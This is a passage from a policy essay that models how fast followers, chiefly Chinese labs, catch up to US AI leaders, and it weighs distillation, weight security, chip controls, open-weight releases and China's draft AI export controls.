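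A leader facing the first follower can hardly slow down without losing its lead, while one facing the third could stop for most of a year.

The difference hardly matters for a very short pause. If the leader stops completely for one month, the gap falls from four months to about three in all three cases. This supports Abu Baker's claim in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) that the United States could slow down for a month without risking its lead. He also argues that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could begin by coordinating among themselves. A commenter replying to him put Kimi K3.1 Pro six months behind on Epoch AI's general index, level with a model from April. However, we can infer little about a year-long pause from the case for a one-month pause.

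tilmanr and Schaeffer divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic chips, talent and data, and US-derived ones. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the help that US models give Chinese engineers. This division doesn't quite match h and k. A smuggled chip goes on working after American labs slow down, so it belongs in h. So does most of the help an engineer gets from a model that is already on sale. Distillation belongs in k, because a follower gains less from it as the gap narrows.

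### What evidence would separate h from k

A researcher could in principle estimate h and k from history by plotting how fast followers improved against how far behind they were at the time. Since the follower's pace is h + kG, the slope of the line would be k, and its value at a gap of zero would be h. But there are only a few years of data, and chip supplies, budgets and training methods all changed during them.

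Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, found that open models were staying roughly six months behind and expected a gap of six to nine months to remain normal. A steady gap has more than one possible explanation. It could suggest some transfer from the leader, because followers that were slower and copied nothing would fall further behind. Epoch AI tentatively offers a simpler explanation, that the gap in capabilities has stayed about the same because the gap in computing power has. If capability depends on the logarithm of computing power, a follower with a constant fraction of the leader's computing power will trail by a constant time without copying anything. In the catch-up model that means h = 1 and k = 0, and a leader that slowed by a quarter would lose a four-month lead in 16 months.

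The truth is probably somewhere in between. Cheaper training alone can't explain such short lags, so followers must be getting help or using their computing power unusually well. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts think Chinese labs have become more efficient as well as using distillation. Efficiency they developed themselves raises h, and they would keep it if American labs slowed down.

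There is one rough estimate of h. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calculates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The Chinese lab's own pace would then be about 0.53 times the US lab's, close to the middle case in the table. The calculation accounts only for computing power, and it depends on how well research divides into parallel experiments, which nobody knows precisely.

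Knowing how h differs between skills would also help. Lambert expects open models to stay closest to the frontier in coding, where public code is plentiful and software can check whether an answer works. Software can also check the result of a hacking exercise, so followers may be able to learn much of hacking without training on a stronger model's outputs. If so, h is higher for cyberattacks than for fields that depend on scarce expert data, and slowing the frontier would delay cyberattacks less than other dangers.

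A sudden change in what followers can copy would be a better experiment. If American companies shut off most distillation in one month, k should fall at once while h stays the same. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, the state of their chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. These pressures overlap, so a wider gap would not show which one caused it. Chinese labs could answer the question much faster from their own training records, but they have no reason to publish them.

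### Choices that alter how fast capabilities spread

Leaders can reduce k by publishing less about their methods. Lambert describes this as working imperfectly, because researchers in Silicon Valley discuss technical secrets with friends at other companies, and Chinese labs build openly on one another's work regardless of what American companies publish. Publishing less also hinders university researchers, including those who study safety. Leaders themselves benefit from openness elsewhere. Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models.

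Epoch AI points out that companies could also keep their strongest models to themselves or offer them only to chosen customers, which would make distillation difficult. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, but GLM-5.3 had similar kinds of hacking ability less than five months later. The gap might have been shorter without that restriction.

Restrictions on access also hamper research. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive hacking find it much harder to get special access than those who study defence. Researchers who study offence can use an open model instead, so the restrictions push them towards followers' products.

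tilmanr and Schaeffer consider distillation the most promising target, because it plausibly contributes a lot and is comparatively easy to fix. "Comparatively" is important there, because resellers can replace banned accounts. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Stricter checks on customers would help, but they would also burden honest customers and small developers, and a ban on learning from a model's answers would protect the largest companies from competition. Stoica raised a related worry, that the most powerful systems would end up in the hands of a few companies.

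Theft of the weights would erase the gap at once, however small k is and however slow the follower. Harjas (2026) argues in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that it makes no sense for laboratories to push the frontier until they can withstand attacks by states. His evidence includes a July break-in at OpenAI, in which the security startup Hacktron took over two employee accounts. Taking over accounts falls far short of copying weights, but a state would have far more time and money than a startup. In the catch-up model with the starting values, a leader whose lead fell to zero would regain a lead of only about two months over the next six months. If the stolen model could do AI research by itself, the thief's own pace would rise too, and the leader might never regain its lead.

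Security is therefore the measure with the most benefit relative to its drawbacks. Outside researchers and customers lose only some convenience, and security is useful whether or not the leader slows down. Parrack adds that slowing down gives laboratories time to improve their security, which they are not on course to do without government help.

### Chip controls

Chip controls mostly reduce h. Parrack estimates that the United States as a whole has about nine times China's AI computing power, and considers this a more reliable advantage than a few months' lead in models. A US lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about two sevenths of its own computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. If that is right, American companies could slow down considerably before the follower's own pace exceeded theirs. But Parrack acknowledges that distillation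 or theft could take away the lead, and considers the possibility that China would pool its computing power while the US did not. A single Chinese developer with most of the country's chips would have a much higher h than any of today's followers.

Evidence on whether the controls have worked is mixed. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the gap narrowed from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while the US was tightening its controls. This suggests that controls alone may not preserve a lead, but the gap might have closed faster without them. Most other estimates of the gap are also longer. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies were finding ways round them.

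Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres so quickly and China is behind in making chips. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. Epoch AI is much less sure about the longer run, when China may make enough chips of its own.

Chip controls can also push followers to publish their models' weights, which is the behaviour that makes the least careful developer dangerous. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that a company short of chips has trouble serving its users while training its next model. Publishing the weights lets other companies serve those users, which helps a developer like Moonshot AI that can't meet demand on its own computers. Tighter chip controls may therefore slow followers while making them more open. A chip shortage also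 makes distillation more valuable, because it replaces some of the computing a follower would otherwise need.

### Why followers give their models away

Chinese startups gain a good deal from openness besides relief from the chip shortage. Webster writes that after DeepSeek's success, others saw that a free model could attract investment and talent. People who build on Alibaba's Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. Cheap models also undercut the high prices that American companies depend on. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites.

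Lambert finds that only the most successful open models get much use, so a company that deliberately released a weaker model could lose most of its users to competitors. This is one reason to think followers will respond more to rules that bind all of them than to appeals for individual caution.

Companies change their minds about openness. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in 2024, and the company later moved towards closed models. Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to closed models, released an open one and cited DeepSeek's success. Epoch AI saw signs in April that Alibaba was turning towards closed releases. Openness seems to suit companies that need attention more than those that can already charge for access. If that pattern holds, some followers may stop publishing their best models as they catch up.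 That would not change the gap between them and the leading developers, but it would put those models back behind their host's safeguards.

### What Beijing permits

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness, which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. But he next spoke of the need for security and controllability. Chinese rules on generative AI similarly require "equal emphasis on development and security". Webster concludes that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

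He doubts that fear of dissidents will change its mind, because the authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to use to reach people, and the best models require expensive hardware. He thinks a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change it. When he wrote in August, American and British tests had recently found Chinese models well behind in hacking. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 eleven days later.

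On 16 October the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report that the proposal would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. A commerce ministry spokesperson said such tools could harm national security and humanity's common security if non-state or malicious groups obtained them. This concern is close to the American one about open weights.

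The draft would nonetheless allow most open releases. It provides near-automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology and doesn't cover technology that is already public. It also exempts access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, so a Chinese company could still sell foreigners access to a restricted model running on the company's own computers.

The draft rules' effect on a general model that can also write exploits depends largely on how officials would classify it. The rules would hardly affect it if officials treated it as an ordinary language model. If they treated it as banned malware technology, its developer presumably couldn't publish the weights, since near-automatic licences cover only restricted technology. The rules also exempt technology already in the public domain, so they wouldn't cover a dangerous model that a company published before they took effect.

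Public comments on the draft list closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, requires exporters to register before they sell the listed technologies abroad, license them for foreign use or pass control of them to a foreign owner. Registration gives the government information but doesn't require a company to wait for approval. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly going further and restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

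Such rules could reduce the number of careless releases without slowing Chinese development. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes some movement towards cooperation on the larger danger. On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it didn't call for slowing down. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If it succeeds, it will develop AI faster, and American companies will have less room to slow down alone.
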